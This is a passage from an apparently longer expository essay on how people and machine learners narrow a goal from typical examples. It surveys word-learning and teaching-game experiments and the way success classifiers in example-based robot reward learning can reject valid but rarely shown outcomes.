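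Other experiments have failed to find the narrowing effect or have found its opposite. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, suspected that the effect came from seeing the examples side by side, which makes small shared details easier to notice. When three similar objects appeared together, adults extended the word to 11% of the objects that matched only at the level of "dog" or "pepper", compared with 48% after a single example. When the three appeared one after another, the figure was 53%, compared with 31% after one. Six similar objects in succession gave 52%, although the size principle predicts that six would narrow the meaning more than three.

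Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 online experiments with 50 people each to find out why the results differed. They concluded that the order of the trials mattered more than the timing of the pictures. Xu and Tenenbaum had shown adults the single examples first, but in the experiments where Spencer and colleagues found no narrowing, the sets of similar objects came first. Lewis and Frank found a large narrowing effect, of 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations, when single examples came first, even if the pictures appeared in succession. The effect disappeared or reversed when sets of three came first.

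Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has already seen three green peppers treats a later single pepper as the fourth. That person would interpret the word narrowly in both cases, so the difference between the cases would disappear. But the order had this effect even when the single pepper had a different name from the earlier three, and a pepper with a new name should not count as a fourth example of the old word. Lewis and Frank reply that people may not have paid much attention to the names. Their account also does not explain why participants in the study by Spencer and colleagues extended the word so widely after seeing six similar objects before any single examples.

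Jenkins and colleagues found a different exception, among young children. Xu and Tenenbaum's model predicts that children who know more categories will narrow more, because they have a larger number of narrow meanings to consider. Jenkins and colleagues asked the parents of 41 children which of 30 category names their child knew. The children who knew fewer names extended a new word to 26% of the objects at the "dog" level after one example and to none after three. Those who knew more names showed no such drop. In a second experiment, coloured tape on two of the three toys made it obvious that the three were different objects, and the more knowledgeable children still did not narrow. Each condition had only about ten children, but the second result makes chance a less likely explanation.

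The experiments show that people often narrow a word's meaning after similar examples, and more so when someone who knows the word picked them. How much they narrow it depends on the procedure and varies between people, and the size principle alone does not predict this variation. None of the experiments gave people ten examples, so they don't show that people would ever become as confident as the robot in the first row of the table.

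### Which machines narrow in this way

Xu and Tenenbaum also compared their model with other learners. One chose the smallest category that fitted all the examples. Like people, it restricted the word to Dalmatians after seeing three of them, but it also did so after only one. Another used the size principle but considered only the most probable meaning. It also narrowed the word after three Dalmatians, but it could not represent uncertainty after one.

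Learners without the size principle did not narrow in this way. In an exemplar learner, repeating an example multiplies all the scores by the same factor. Under the exemplar formula given earlier, three photographs of the same table give every table three times the score that one photograph would, so the ratios between the scores stay the same.

A simple neural network failed for a related reason. It strengthened the link between a feature and a word whenever they occurred together. Every Dalmatian is also a dog, so after three Dalmatians the word "fep" has occurred with dog features as often as with Dalmatian features. Xu and Tenenbaum argue that standard neural networks have the same problem, though developers could add a version of the size principle to them.

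The crucial difference between learners is whether they have to predict which examples turn up or only how people judge them. A model that fits a probability distribution to the user's photographs has to predict the examples, so it behaves much like the robot that assumes uniform picking. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability it gives to round tables leaves less for the tables in the photographs. If it spreads its probability evenly over 100 arrangements, each photograph gets 1/100. If it uses only the 20 ordinary ones, each gets 1/20. Training favours the narrower distribution because it makes the photographs more probable.

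Some learners that infer a reward from demonstrations have the same tendency. If a learner of the kind Jeon and colleagues describe assumes that people choose at random among the n tables with the highest reward, it assigns each one a probability of 1/n, which is the size principle again.

A classifier that estimates whether each table is valid need not assume strong sampling. It can give all 100 arrangements a probability close to 1, because raising its estimate for the round table doesn't require lowering any other. But if it is trained only on valid tables, it can fit them perfectly by accepting everything, including a bare table. It therefore needs examples of failure, and these strongly affect how narrow it becomes. If the failures are tables without cutlery or chairs, the classifier may well accept the round table. When robots learn from labelled successes and unlabelled attempts, however,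 the developer risks treating every unlabelled table as a failure. The round tables would then all be among the failures, and the classifier would learn to reject them.

A reward model that learns from comparisons also has no built-in size principle. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts only which output wins, not why both tables in a comparison were rectangular. A model that relies on resemblance could still score the round table unfairly low if the comparisons never include a round one.

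Xu and Tenenbaum's comparison covered small models with features chosen by hand. A large language model given ten examples in its instructions could behave in either way, since it has learned from text in which people often choose examples on purpose. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same ten ordinary tables under two descriptions, one in which the user selected them to show what a valid table looks like, and another in which the robot proposed them and the user approved each one. If the model accepted fewer round tables under the first description, it would be treating the user's selection as evidence of a narrower goal, as people did with three Dalmatians.

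## Teaching games: which examples people choose for a learner

The robot became certain that only ordinary tables were valid because it misjudged its user and because the user had photographed mostly ordinary tables. Psychologists use teaching games to study how people choose examples. A participant learns a category, or sees one laid out on a desk or screen, and then picks examples to help someone else learn it. In most of these games, people begin with clear cases. Many also choose examples that show how far the category extends, especially when they can see where it ends.

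### Clear cases first

In *Teaching by Examples* (1997), Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues ran four experiments, with 90, 90, 115 and 117 participants, in which people learned a category and then taught it. The teachers largely agreed on what to show and in what order, typically starting with several ideal members, then an ideal non-member, then borderline cases. In a fifth experiment, with 60 participants, people learned more efficiently from the order teachers had chosen than from sequences that emphasised the category's borders or took one dimension at a time.

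A user who taught the household robot this way would first send several photographs of tables clearly laid for four. The user might then send a photograph of a bare table as an obvious failure, followed by doubtful cases, such as a table with four plates and three chairs. If the user stopped after three photographs, the robot would probably receive only clear successes.

People start in much the same way when the learner is a robot. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to arrange cards with photographs of everyday objects along a ruler, by how easily a person could pick up each object with one hand. The participants wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each card. They then taught the distinction to a humanlike robot by holding up as few cards as they felt necessary, one at a time. They used about eight on average. The robot followed movement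 with its gaze but, unknown to the participants, learned nothing.

Two cards would have been enough to teach a robot that considered only position on the ruler: the least graspable object that still counted as graspable, and the nearest object that did not. Nobody started with those cards. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else. Most of them said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples. When Khan and colleagues grouped the full sequences, they found that 14 people started at the two extremes and worked inwards, 14 moved along the ruler from one end towards the other, and three showed only graspable objects.

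Starting at the extremes makes sense if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Two objects on either side of the boundary are almost equally graspable, but they may differ a great deal in colour, weight or shape, and the learner could easily mistake one of those differences for the point of the lesson. Khan and colleagues model this with objects that have a value between 0 and 1 on each of several features. Only the first feature determines the label, with a cut-off at 1/2. The learner picks at random from all the single-feature cut-offs that fit the examples so far. If the teacher gives one positive and one negative example, and the gaps between them on the irrelevant features add up to c, the best place for the positive example is:

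a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2

The negative example should be at 1 − a. With no irrelevant features, c is 0 and a is 1/2, so the teacher should start at the boundary. With ten features in all, c averages 3 and a is 0.94, close to the extreme. By the same model, with c at 3, starting near the extremes gives a modest advantage, with an expected error after two examples of about 44%, compared with 50% for examples at the boundary. As further examples rule out the irrelevant features, c shrinks and the best examples move towards the boundary, as many of the human teachers' examples did.

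A clear case is not necessarily a typical one. The most graspable object is at the far end of the scale, like the diet food with the fewest calories, not near the average one. Clear examples of laid tables may often be typical too, since few people would question a rectangular table with two settings on each side. But a round table with four complete settings is just as clear and less common. Neither study reports how common the chosen examples were, so the results better support the claim that people begin with clear cases than that they begin with common ones.

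### A teacher who anticipates the learner

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, set out a mathematical model of what a helpful teacher should show and what a learner should infer from it. In their model of pedagogical sampling, h is the category or rule and d is the set of examples:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) · P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) · P(h′)

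In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would make the learner more confident in the right category, and the constant α sets how strongly. At 0 the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit, and at very high values the teacher picks only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1. The second equation is Bayes' rule, with a sum over every category h′ that the learner considers possible. The learner works out how likely a helpful teacher would be to choose these examples for each category, and combines this with the prior, P(h).

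Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random, work out what the learner would infer, adjust the teacher's choices to account for that, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose again that the robot finds it equally plausible that only the 20 ordinary arrangements are valid and that all 100 are. If the user picks uniformly from the valid arrangements, one photograph of an ordinary table favours the narrow reading by 5 to 1. A user who means all 100 and foresees this will tend to avoid ordinary tables, showing one only 4% of the time instead of 20%. A robot that expects this will treat an ordinary table as evidence of 25 to 1 for the narrow reading. Another round of the same reasoning gives 105 to 1, and the ratio keeps growing. In the limit, a user who means all 100 never shows an ordinary table, so the robot takes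 one photograph of an ordinary table as proof of the narrow reading. A user and a robot that both reason this way would understand each other perfectly, but if a user who means all 100 simply photographs last night's ordinary dinner table, the robot will wrongly rule out the other 80 arrangements.

People follow the model in simple games. In the rectangle game, Shafto and colleagues showed 18 students a series of rectangles and asked them to choose points, inside or outside, that would help a learner infer each one. When the students had two points to give, corners accounted for 87% of the inside points after adjusting for area, and the zone nearest the edge accounted for 97% of the outside points. The students mostly avoided the centre, although it is the average of the points inside, all of which belong to the rectangle equally.

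Learners also expected teachers to pick points in the corners. When students heard that a teacher had picked two points inside a rectangle, they tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners. Students who had picked the two points themselves, to test where the rectangle was, did not tend to do this.

Even children can choose informative examples. Shafto and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Rhodes and others in which six-year-olds had to teach a fact about dogs. The children were more likely to choose a golden retriever, a Dalmatian and a collie than three Dalmatians. *Controlling the message* tested preschoolers with blocks, and 20 of the 32 children who had to teach a rule picked a pair that conveyed it best. Random choices would have produced such a pair at most a third of the time.

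These results seem to conflict with those of Avrahami and colleagues, whose teachers preferred examples well away from the boundary. Shafto and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily people could tell examples apart. In the rectangle game the edge was a visible line, but the earlier experiments used semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, and similar ones were hard to distinguish. A learner could easily mistake a semicircle near the boundary for a member of the other category. When Shafto and colleagues added these errors to their model, it also favoured positive examples away from the boundary.

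### When the learner thinks an arbitrary choice is a lesson

A rectangle has no typical points in the everyday sense, so Shafto and colleagues also tested a category with common and rare members. They gave 28 students 27 cards, each showing a "widget", a box with a line inside. The lines ranged from 8 to 22 millimetres, most of them near the average of 14.5. Each student chose three cards to teach somebody about the distribution of lengths. Nearly half chose one of the six shortest lines, one of the six longest and one from the middle 15. Drawing three cards at random would produce such a set about 18% of the time.

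This is close to a proper test of the claim that people choose typical examples, because the researchers knew all the valid options and how common each length was. The result went against the claim, since the teachers' sets covered a wider range than random sets did and so overrepresented the rare lengths. The instructions may have encouraged this, because people asked to convey a distribution have an obvious reason to show its extent. A user who wants a table laid is not given that instruction.

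Another 84 people then saw three widgets and rated how likely each of nine new lines was to be a widget. Some saw sets that teachers had chosen and others saw random sets. Independently of this, the researchers told some people that a teacher had chosen the cards and others that the cards were a random sample. People who believed a teacher had chosen the cards generalised less broadly, whichever cards they saw. The broadest ratings came from people who saw a teacher's cards but thought they were random, and the narrowest from people who saw random cards but thought a teacher had chosen them.

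The group that generalized most narrowly made an error much like prototype bias. Suppose the three random lines measure 13, 14 and 16 millimetres. A learner who expects a helpful teacher to mark the extremes will conclude that widgets run from about 13 to 16 millimetres, and will doubt a 20-millimetre line that is in fact a widget. The conclusion is reasonable given that expectation, but the expectation is wrong because the lines are an arbitrary sample, in which common lengths dominate, and nobody chose them to show the limits. A robot would make the same mistake if it treated a user's snapshots as a carefully planned lesson.

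The experiment doesn't measure how much of this narrowing was false rejection. Five of the nine test lines were shorter than 8 millimetres or longer than 22, and a learner who generalises less broadly will also be more likely to correctly reject those. Shafto and colleagues compared the overall spread of the ratings, which combines correct and false rejections.

Children make a similar inference from a demonstration. The toy experiment that Lewis and Frank describe comes from *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011). The toy could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection of the child's face. An experimenter told some of the 85 preschoolers that she would show them how it worked, then made it squeak. Left to play, these children found an average of 0.72 of the other three functions, compared with 1.2 among children who saw her make it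 squeak, apparently by accident, and 1.15 among children who saw no demonstration.

In a fourth group, the experimenter gave the same lesson but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. These children discovered 1.3 of the other functions on average. They had seen as much teaching as the first group but had less reason to think the lesson was complete. In a second experiment, with 64 children, overhearing the lesson also limited exploration if the pupil was another child, but not if the pupil was the child's own parent. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that the children expected a teacher to leave things out for an adult, who might know different things. They acknowledge that the children may instead have paid less attention when the pupil was a parent.

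A later study, *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, reports that teaching instructions reduced the number of functions preschoolers discovered only when the instructions came with a demonstration of the target function. The children therefore seem to have reacted to what the teacher chose to show, not merely to the teacher's presence.

Something similar to the interrupted lesson can happen in the table example. A user may send one photograph, intending to add others, and then forget. If the robot treats that photograph as the finished lesson, it will assume the user deliberately left out every other arrangement.

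### Where untrained teachers fall short

People who want to help a learner don't always choose a good set of examples. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, asked 24 people to teach a robot called Simon what a "house" is, using pairs of paper shapes. A house had a pink triangle on top and a square below. The size of either piece and the colour of the square did not matter.

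The best possible lesson takes five examples. After one house, 64 rules are possible, because each of the six features (the colour, shape and size of both pieces) may or may not matter. A second house that differs from the first in all three irrelevant features reduces the number to 8. Three non-houses follow, each with one relevant feature changed, and each halves the number of possible rules until one is left.

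Twenty-two of the 24 teachers began with a house, but only two gave a second house that changed every irrelevant feature at once. Most changed at most two features at a time. Six of the 24 gave Simon enough information to identify the rule exactly. Another eight left some doubt about the rule, but Simon still classified every pair of shapes correctly. He made mistakes with the remaining ten. Like most of these teachers, a user who photographs four different dinners on the same rectangular table leaves an irrelevant feature unchanged.

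Cakmak and Thomaz then tested whether guidance helps. Twenty people taught a simulated Simon without advice, then taught it a new concept with advice. The researchers advised ten of them to use as few examples and questions as possible. These ten hardly changed their mix of good and bad examples, and some seem to have stopped too early. Only two of the ten identified the rule exactly, compared with eight of the 20 before any advice.

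The researchers gave the other ten teachers the best strategy, which has three parts: show an example, show another with every irrelevant feature changed, then change the relevant features one at a time. Seven of them varied the irrelevant features as asked. Most had trouble with the non-examples, and only one taught the concept in five steps. But two well-chosen positive examples were enough for Simon to classify every pair correctly. Among the teachers who got him to do so, those given the strategy needed an average of 3.1 steps, including test questions, compared with 7.3 for those told only to be brief. People seem able to give varied examples when someone explains what to vary, though they rarely vary them fully on their own.

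People who can give only one example can't vary anything from one example to the next. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, had 151 people make a single necklace of ten beads in two colours to teach a learner three short patterns. Many necklaces contain any given three patterns, but some are more misleading because they also fit more wrong sets of patterns. If 0 and 1 stand for the colours and the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, the necklace 0000000111 also fits 13 wrong sets, while 0001100011 fits 46. The pedagogical model therefore ranks the first necklace higher, and it tends to choose simpler necklaces than a random choice would.

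The human teachers made even simpler necklaces. This seems to be partly because they expected the learner to read from left to right, so they placed the three patterns one after another from the left. The model fitted their choices best when Ham and colleagues added this expectation, and less well with a preference for simplicity alone.

The 295 other people who tried to recover the patterns did best with necklaces that people had made, although on average they found only about one pattern in three. A simple necklace is therefore a good choice for teaching, but it is not typical of the valid necklaces, most of which are less orderly. A learner that mistook that order for part of the goal would underrate a valid but irregular necklace. Learners in the experiment did not have to judge irregular necklaces, so the results can't show whether people make that mistake.

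In a small study, *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked 39 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to teach four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits". The workers could write as many examples as they liked, and they labeled each one as following the rule or breaking it. Many gave near misses, writing a string that followed the rule, such as 12345, and then altering it slightly to break the rule, as in 1234. But some gave only one example, and on average 6.6% of the labels were wrong.

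Ouyang and Frank showed each set to ten other people, who tried to guess the rule. Some thought the five digits had to be in increasing order, probably because several teachers had used 12345. That is perhaps the first five-digit string that comes to mind, and its digits are conspicuously in order, which the rule does not require. Anyone who thought the order mattered would reject 58432, a valid string. Ouyang and Frank don't report how often this happened.

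They also built a program that assumed a helpful teacher had chosen its example strings, and compared it with one that assumed the strings were random. Each program had to choose among three rules. The program that assumed a helpful teacher generally gave the right rule a higher probability, in one setting 0.8 against 0.25. Assuming a helpful teacher misled people about the widgets, but it is useful when a teacher really has chosen the examples.

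### Why easy examples suit human learners

Teachers may favour clear examples because people learn well from them. Psychologists call a training set idealised if it leaves out or plays down ambiguous cases. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) calculated which 20 lines would best teach someone to sort lines into "short" and "long". They used an exemplar model of a learner who could retrieve only a few stored lines at a time.

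The best set for this learner was two tight groups, one of short lines and one of long lines, both far from the boundary. If the stored examples lie close to the boundary, those from both categories resemble a new line almost equally, and a learner who recalls only a few can easily recall the wrong ones. The model predicted a test error of 24.5% after training on the distant groups and 39.7% after training on two groups close to the boundary. Lines that spread outwards from the boundary gave 26.1%, and random lines averaged 33.2%. For a learner with a much larger capacity, all three designed sets gave 21.6%, the lowest error possible given that the correct labels in the test were partly random.

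Patil and colleagues then trained 600 people online, each on one of the four sets. The results followed the pattern for limited memory. People did best after training on the distant groups or the spread-out lines, with no significant difference between the two, and worst after training on the groups near the boundary. When participants saw the two lines nearest the boundary side by side, 97% could tell which was longer, so poor eyesight doesn't explain the results.

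A reviewer for NIPS, which published the paper, objected that the comparison included only one set that was not idealised, the random one. Unlike the designed sets, the random set also contained misleading labels, so cleaner labels may explain part of the advantage. They can't explain all of it, because people did even worse with the groups near the boundary, which also had clean labels.

The argument for clear examples therefore holds for human learners but doesn't easily extend to machines. A machine that can use all its stored examples at once gains nothing from keeping them away from the boundary. The distant groups also worked because people saw both categories and could place the boundary between them. A learner who sees only a tight group of long lines can't tell how short a line can be and still count as long. Similarly, a user who gives a robot only photographs of success supplies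 half of an idealised set and omits the examples of failure that would help the robot place the boundary.

### Centre or edge

The experiments differ in how many examples people could give and in how easily they could see the limits of the category.

| Study | Examples allowed | Could teachers see the limits? | What they tended to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ham and colleagues, necklaces | One | They knew the patterns exactly | A simple necklace |
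| Shafto and colleagues, rectangles | Two | Yes, as a line on the screen | Points in the corners |
| Shafto and colleagues, widgets | Three | The shortest and longest were in view | One short, one medium, one long (about half of them) |
| Khan and colleagues, graspable objects | Any number, about eight on average | They had set the limit themselves | Extreme objects first |
| Ouyang and Frank, strings | Any number, from one to 13 | They had the rule in words | Strings that fit, with near misses |
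| Avrahami and colleagues, semicircles | A sequence | With difficulty | Ideal cases, then borderline ones |

Whether people choose examples near a category's edge seems to depend mostly on whether the edge is visible. People put points in the corners of a rectangle, where a learner could not mistake inside for outside, but avoided the boundary between semicircles, where a learner could confuse the two sides. The same model reproduces both choices once it includes perceptual error. These results come from separate experiments that differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive, not conclusive. Goals such as a tidy room or a helpful answer have no edge that anyone can point to, so we should expect people to stay with clear cases.

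The number of examples probably matters because teachers tend to give clear cases first. A short list will often contain little else, unless two or three well-placed examples can mark the limits, as in the rectangle game. But allowing more examples doesn't ensure more variety. Cakmak and Thomaz let people give as many examples as they wished, and most still failed to vary every irrelevant feature. None of these studies varied only the number of examples allowed.

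All the teachers in the table also knew that they were teaching. Shafto and colleagues point out that people choose differently when they are pursuing a goal of their own. Someone who wants a light on will turn it on, without demonstrating the switch in a way that rules out other explanations of how it works. Similarly, someone who lays a table for dinner will lay it once, in the usual way. A photograph of that table shows a habit, and habits are typical almost by definition. These experiments therefore don't test the case in which typical examples seem most likely, where the learner collects what people happen to do.

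Data annotators, whom developers pay to label or write training data, often have less choice than the teachers in these games. An annotator who compares two answers is usually judging a model's outputs and doesn't choose what the learner sees, so any bias towards typical outputs would have to enter through the annotator's judgments. An annotator who writes an example answer has more freedom, but the task is normally to answer one prompt well, not to show the range of good answers, and annotators rarely know what the others have written. Twenty annotators may each write the most obvious good answer, leaving the developer with similar examples that define a narrow goal nobody intended.

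The Mechanical Turk workers are the closest to annotators in who they were and how they worked. They show that ordinary paid workers can produce near misses and contrasting pairs when asked to teach. But they had an exact rule to work from, and annotators who judge helpfulness don't. The people who write the examples in OpenAI's Model Spec are more like the teachers in these games, since they know the rule and deliberately choose cases near its boundary. A household user with a camera wants the robot to understand, as a teacher does, but sees no boundary to mark and may never think to send a photograph of a badly laid table.

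## Robots trained from pictures of a finished task

In example-based control, a robot learns a task from pictures of the finished result, so the user doesn't have to write a reward function. Training a classifier to recognize success also requires examples of failure, which a user who sends only photographs of well-laid tables doesn't provide. VICE, a method that Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2018, uses the robot's own attempts as the failures. Even a perfectly trained classifier of this kind gives low scores to valid results that the user rarely shows.

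### From photographs to a reward

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The user supplies images of the finished task, which are labelled 1. The robot acts for a while, and images of the states it reaches are labelled 0. A classifier trained on both sets estimates the probability that an image is labelled 1, and that estimate, or its logarithm, is the reward. The robot adjusts its behaviour to reach states with higher rewards, images of its new states are added to the set labelled 0, and the classifier trains again.

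At first nearly all the labels are correct, because a robot that moves at random rarely lays a table. The labels become less accurate as the robot improves, because its successes are also labeled as failures.

### What the ideal classifier computes

Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of images from the user and the robot. Let pE be an arrangement's share of the user's examples and pR its share of the robot's states. With enough data, the ideal classifier gives the arrangement this score:

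score = pE / (pE + pR)

An arrangement's score is the fraction of its images that came from the user. Suppose a rectangular table and a round one are both valid, but the rectangular table makes up 30% of the user's photographs and the round one 0.1%. The robot lays each 20% of the time. With 1,000 images from each source, 300 images of the rectangular table come from the user and 200 from the robot, so it scores 300/500, or 0.6. The round table has 1 image from the user and 200 from the robot, so it scores 1/201, or about 0.005. A cut-off at 0.5 would falsely reject the round table.

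The classifier fits the data correctly, but it has learned to tell whether an image came from the user, not whether the table is valid. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the score measures validity only if the user and the robot produce each arrangement equally often, which is an unstated assumption of VICE. The classifier treats the user's habits as part of the goal, as did the robot that mistook ten ordinary photographs for a uniform sample of valid tables.

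The scores also change as the robot learns. If it responds to the reward by laying the rectangular table 60% of the time, that table's score falls to 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. If it lays the round table only 0.1% of the time, the round table's score rises to 0.5. In the ideal case, training settles when the robot produces each arrangement exactly as often as the user shows it, and the classifier can no longer tell the robot's tables from the user's. The robot would then lay a round table about once in 1,000 dinners. So the classifier penalises the round table for appearing more often in the robot's work than in the user's photographs, not for being rare.

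A real classifier is a neural network trained on limited data, so it cannot score each arrangement independently. A round table with familiar plates and cutlery may score higher than the formula predicts because it resembles tables in other photographs. Only an experiment can show how closely a given network follows the formula, which describes what the training rewards.

Li and colleagues addressed a related kind of pessimism. Early in training, a classifier can easily separate the user's images from the robot's, so it may score almost everything the robot does near zero, leaving the robot no way to distinguish promising attempts from the rest. They fit the classifier twice for each state they want to score, once with that state added as a success and once as a failure. The reward is the first classifier's probability of success for that state, divided by the sum of that probability and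 the second classifier's probability of failure.

If the classifier treated each arrangement separately, an arrangement that the user never showed and the robot had produced N times would score 1/(N + 2). A new arrangement would start at 0.5, whereas an ordinary classifier could score it near zero. Its score would fall to 0.1 after the robot had produced it eight times, and to 0.01 after 98 times. Scores that start high and fall with repetition help the robot explore, which is what Li and colleagues wanted. But a valid arrangement missing from the user's pictures would also lose its high score, because the classifier counts each time the robot produces it as another failure.

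### Treating the robot's states as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the robot's states should be treated as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures rather than as failures. Positive-unlabelled learning can train a classifier on such a mixture if the share of successes, which Xu and Denil call η, is known or assumed.

The method estimates the failures by subtraction. It takes the loss from labelling every robot state a failure, then subtracts η times the loss from labelling the user's examples failures. If the examples are representative, this removes the robot's successes from the failures on average, without anyone having to identify them. The ideal score becomes:

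score = η · pE / pR

Suppose the robot lays 1,000 tables and half are successes, so η is 0.5. Rectangular tables make up 30% of the user's photographs, so the method infers that 150 of the 500 successes are rectangular. The robot laid 200 rectangular tables, so a rectangular table scores 150/200, or 0.75. The method infers that only 0.1% of the 500 successes are round, which is half a table. The robot also laid 200 round tables, so a round table scores 0.5/200, or 0.0025.

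| | Rectangular table | Round table |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the user's photographs (pE) | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Share of the robot's tables (pR) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score if robot states count as failures | 0.6 | 0.005 |
| Score with the positive-unlabelled correction | 0.75 | 0.0025 |
| Correct score, since both are valid | 1 | 1 |

The correction halves the round table's score. With η at 0.5, it raises the scores of arrangements that are more common in the user's photographs than in the robot's work, and lowers the rest. The ratio between the two tables' scores grows from about 120 to 300.

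The error comes from the usual assumption that the labelled successes are a random sample of all successes. If that were true here, rectangular and round tables would each make up 40% of the photographs, since each accounts for 200 of the robot's 500 successes. Both would then score 0.5 × 0.4/0.2 = 1. The correction works when the robot's successes have been mislabelled as failures, but it doesn't account for kinds of success that the user left out.

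Xu and Denil tested the method in simulation on a walking figure and on a robot arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack two cubes. As examples, they used full demonstrations from a program already trained on the true reward, 50 each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. All the methods did well at walking. On the two harder tasks, the corrected classifier produced clearly better behaviour than one that treated the robot's states as failures.

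They also measured something close to false rejection by testing both classifiers, during training on the lifting task, on expert demonstrations that neither had trained on. The ordinary classifier gave these lower and lower scores, while still accepting the demonstrations it had trained on. The corrected one accepted all of them throughout training. This is good evidence that counting the robot's successes as failures leads a classifier to reject valid results. But the held-out demonstrations came from the same expert as the training ones, so they were probably just as typical.

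In another test, Xu and Denil changed the shapes of the other objects in the tray, so the robot's scene never matched the demonstrations. The corrected method again did better. It worked with an unfamiliar background, but the task was still to lift the same banana.

The share of successes is also uncertain in practice. It should rise as the robot improves, but Xu and Denil used a fixed value. In the lifting task, low values made the classifier label everything a failure, high values made it label everything a success, and 0.5 worked best. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also uses 0.5 throughout. Even the right value determines only how many of the robot's states count as successes. Xu and Denil acknowledge that which states count depends on how the classifier happens to generalise.

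### When the photographs are not a fair sample

In 2019 Masahiro Kato, Takeshi Teshima and Junya Honda proposed a method of positive-unlabelled learning that allows for biased selection, where the labelled successes don't represent all successes. It assumes that the more likely an item is to be positive, the more likely someone is to have labelled it. The method ranks items by a ratio like pE/pR and accepts them from the top down until the share accepted matches the known share of successes.

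This could let the round table count as a success. Its ratio is 0.005, far below the rectangular table's 1.5, but if the user never photographs a failure, every failure has a ratio of zero and ranks below it. Accepting the top half of the robot's tables would include the round one. Strictly speaking, the user's preference for rectangular tables violates the assumption that equally valid tables are equally likely to be photographed, but this does no harm to a yes-or-no verdict as long as every success ranks above every failure.

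This fix requires the true share of successes and at least one photograph of a round table. An arrangement that the user never shows has a ratio of zero, like a failure. Even then, a real network might rank a rectangular table without chairs above the round one, because the rectangular table looks more like the photographs. A robot rewarded by the ranking itself, without the cut-off, would still prefer rectangular tables.

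Eysenbach and colleagues' method, recursive classification of examples, trains a classifier to predict whether the robot will later succeed, without using a separate reward. By default, it assumes that the user visits each state as often as the robot does. In the example, this gives a round table 1/300 the value of a rectangular one, the same ratio as after Xu and Denil's correction.

They also analyse a worst case, in which the robot plans for whichever user habits would make its behaviour look least successful. The value of a state is then proportional to the square root of pE/pR, so the rectangular table is worth about 17 times as much as the round one (the square root of 300). Planning for the worst case therefore narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it.

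Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a robot solving this worst-case problem makes the distribution of its states as close as possible to that of the examples, so it tries to reach many of the successes it was shown, not just the easiest. But it would aim to lay a round table only as often as one appears in the user's photographs, and an arrangement missing from the photographs would still be worth nothing.

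In a small navigation experiment, the user's examples lay in two places, one nearer to the robot's starting point. When the robot learned from a fixed set of past experience, it went straight to the nearer place. When it kept collecting new experience, it visited both. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that frequent visits to one place added many unlabelled copies of it to the data, which lowered its score. The same mechanism that lowers the round table's score can therefore lead a robot to vary its results, but only among those the user has shown.

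### What the recursive classification experiments tested

Eysenbach and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones, including VICE and one by Xu and Denil, on seven simulated tasks such as opening a drawer, closing a box and hammering a nail. Each task came with 200 success examples. Their method did best on all seven and learned some that no other method made progress on. It needed only one example to learn to open a drawer.

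The examples limit what these results show about unusual successes. Eysenbach and colleagues placed the drawer at random positions within a range, but always with the robot's gripper on the handle. In the box examples, the gripper always held the lid. No example showed an open drawer with the gripper elsewhere, though such a drawer is just as open. They measured how far the drawer moved, so a robot could score well even if its classifier rejected every open drawer the gripper wasn't touching.

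Two tasks that used camera images come closer to testing for prototype bias. In one, the robot learned to reach an object whose size changed from one attempt to the next, so it could never exactly reproduce an example. In the other, it had to clear an object off a table, and the examples showed an empty table with the gripper in random positions. The robot made progress on this task, which it did with no other method. It could evidently ignore a feature that varied in the examples. However, neither task had a valid kind of success that was rare or missing in the examples.

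Eysenbach and colleagues also report that their classifier's probabilities were poorly calibrated, even when the robot behaved well. A robot can succeed with a classifier that rejects most valid results, as long as the classifier reliably accepts one result the robot can reach. Good performance on a task is therefore weak evidence against prototype bias.

### Success detectors in 2026

Developers still train classifiers for single tasks. *Physical AI* (2026) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains a success classifier and adds examples to correct its errors. But much of the research has moved to general detectors built on vision-language models, which take both images and text. These judge a video of an attempt against a written instruction, so the user does not need to supply photographs. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such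 methods.

The detectors still need examples of failure, and according to Liang and colleagues they learn mostly from successful demonstrations and artificial failures. *RoboReward* (2026), for example, creates failures by pairing a video of a success with the wrong instruction or by cutting the video short. This avoids labelling all of a robot's successes as failures, but it can still mislabel some. Chen (2026), who uses similar methods in *RoboJev*, notes that a shortened attempt might still fulfil a shorter instruction. If a demonstrator lays a table and then folds the napkins, a video that ends before the napkins are folded may still show a table that satisfies "set the table for four".

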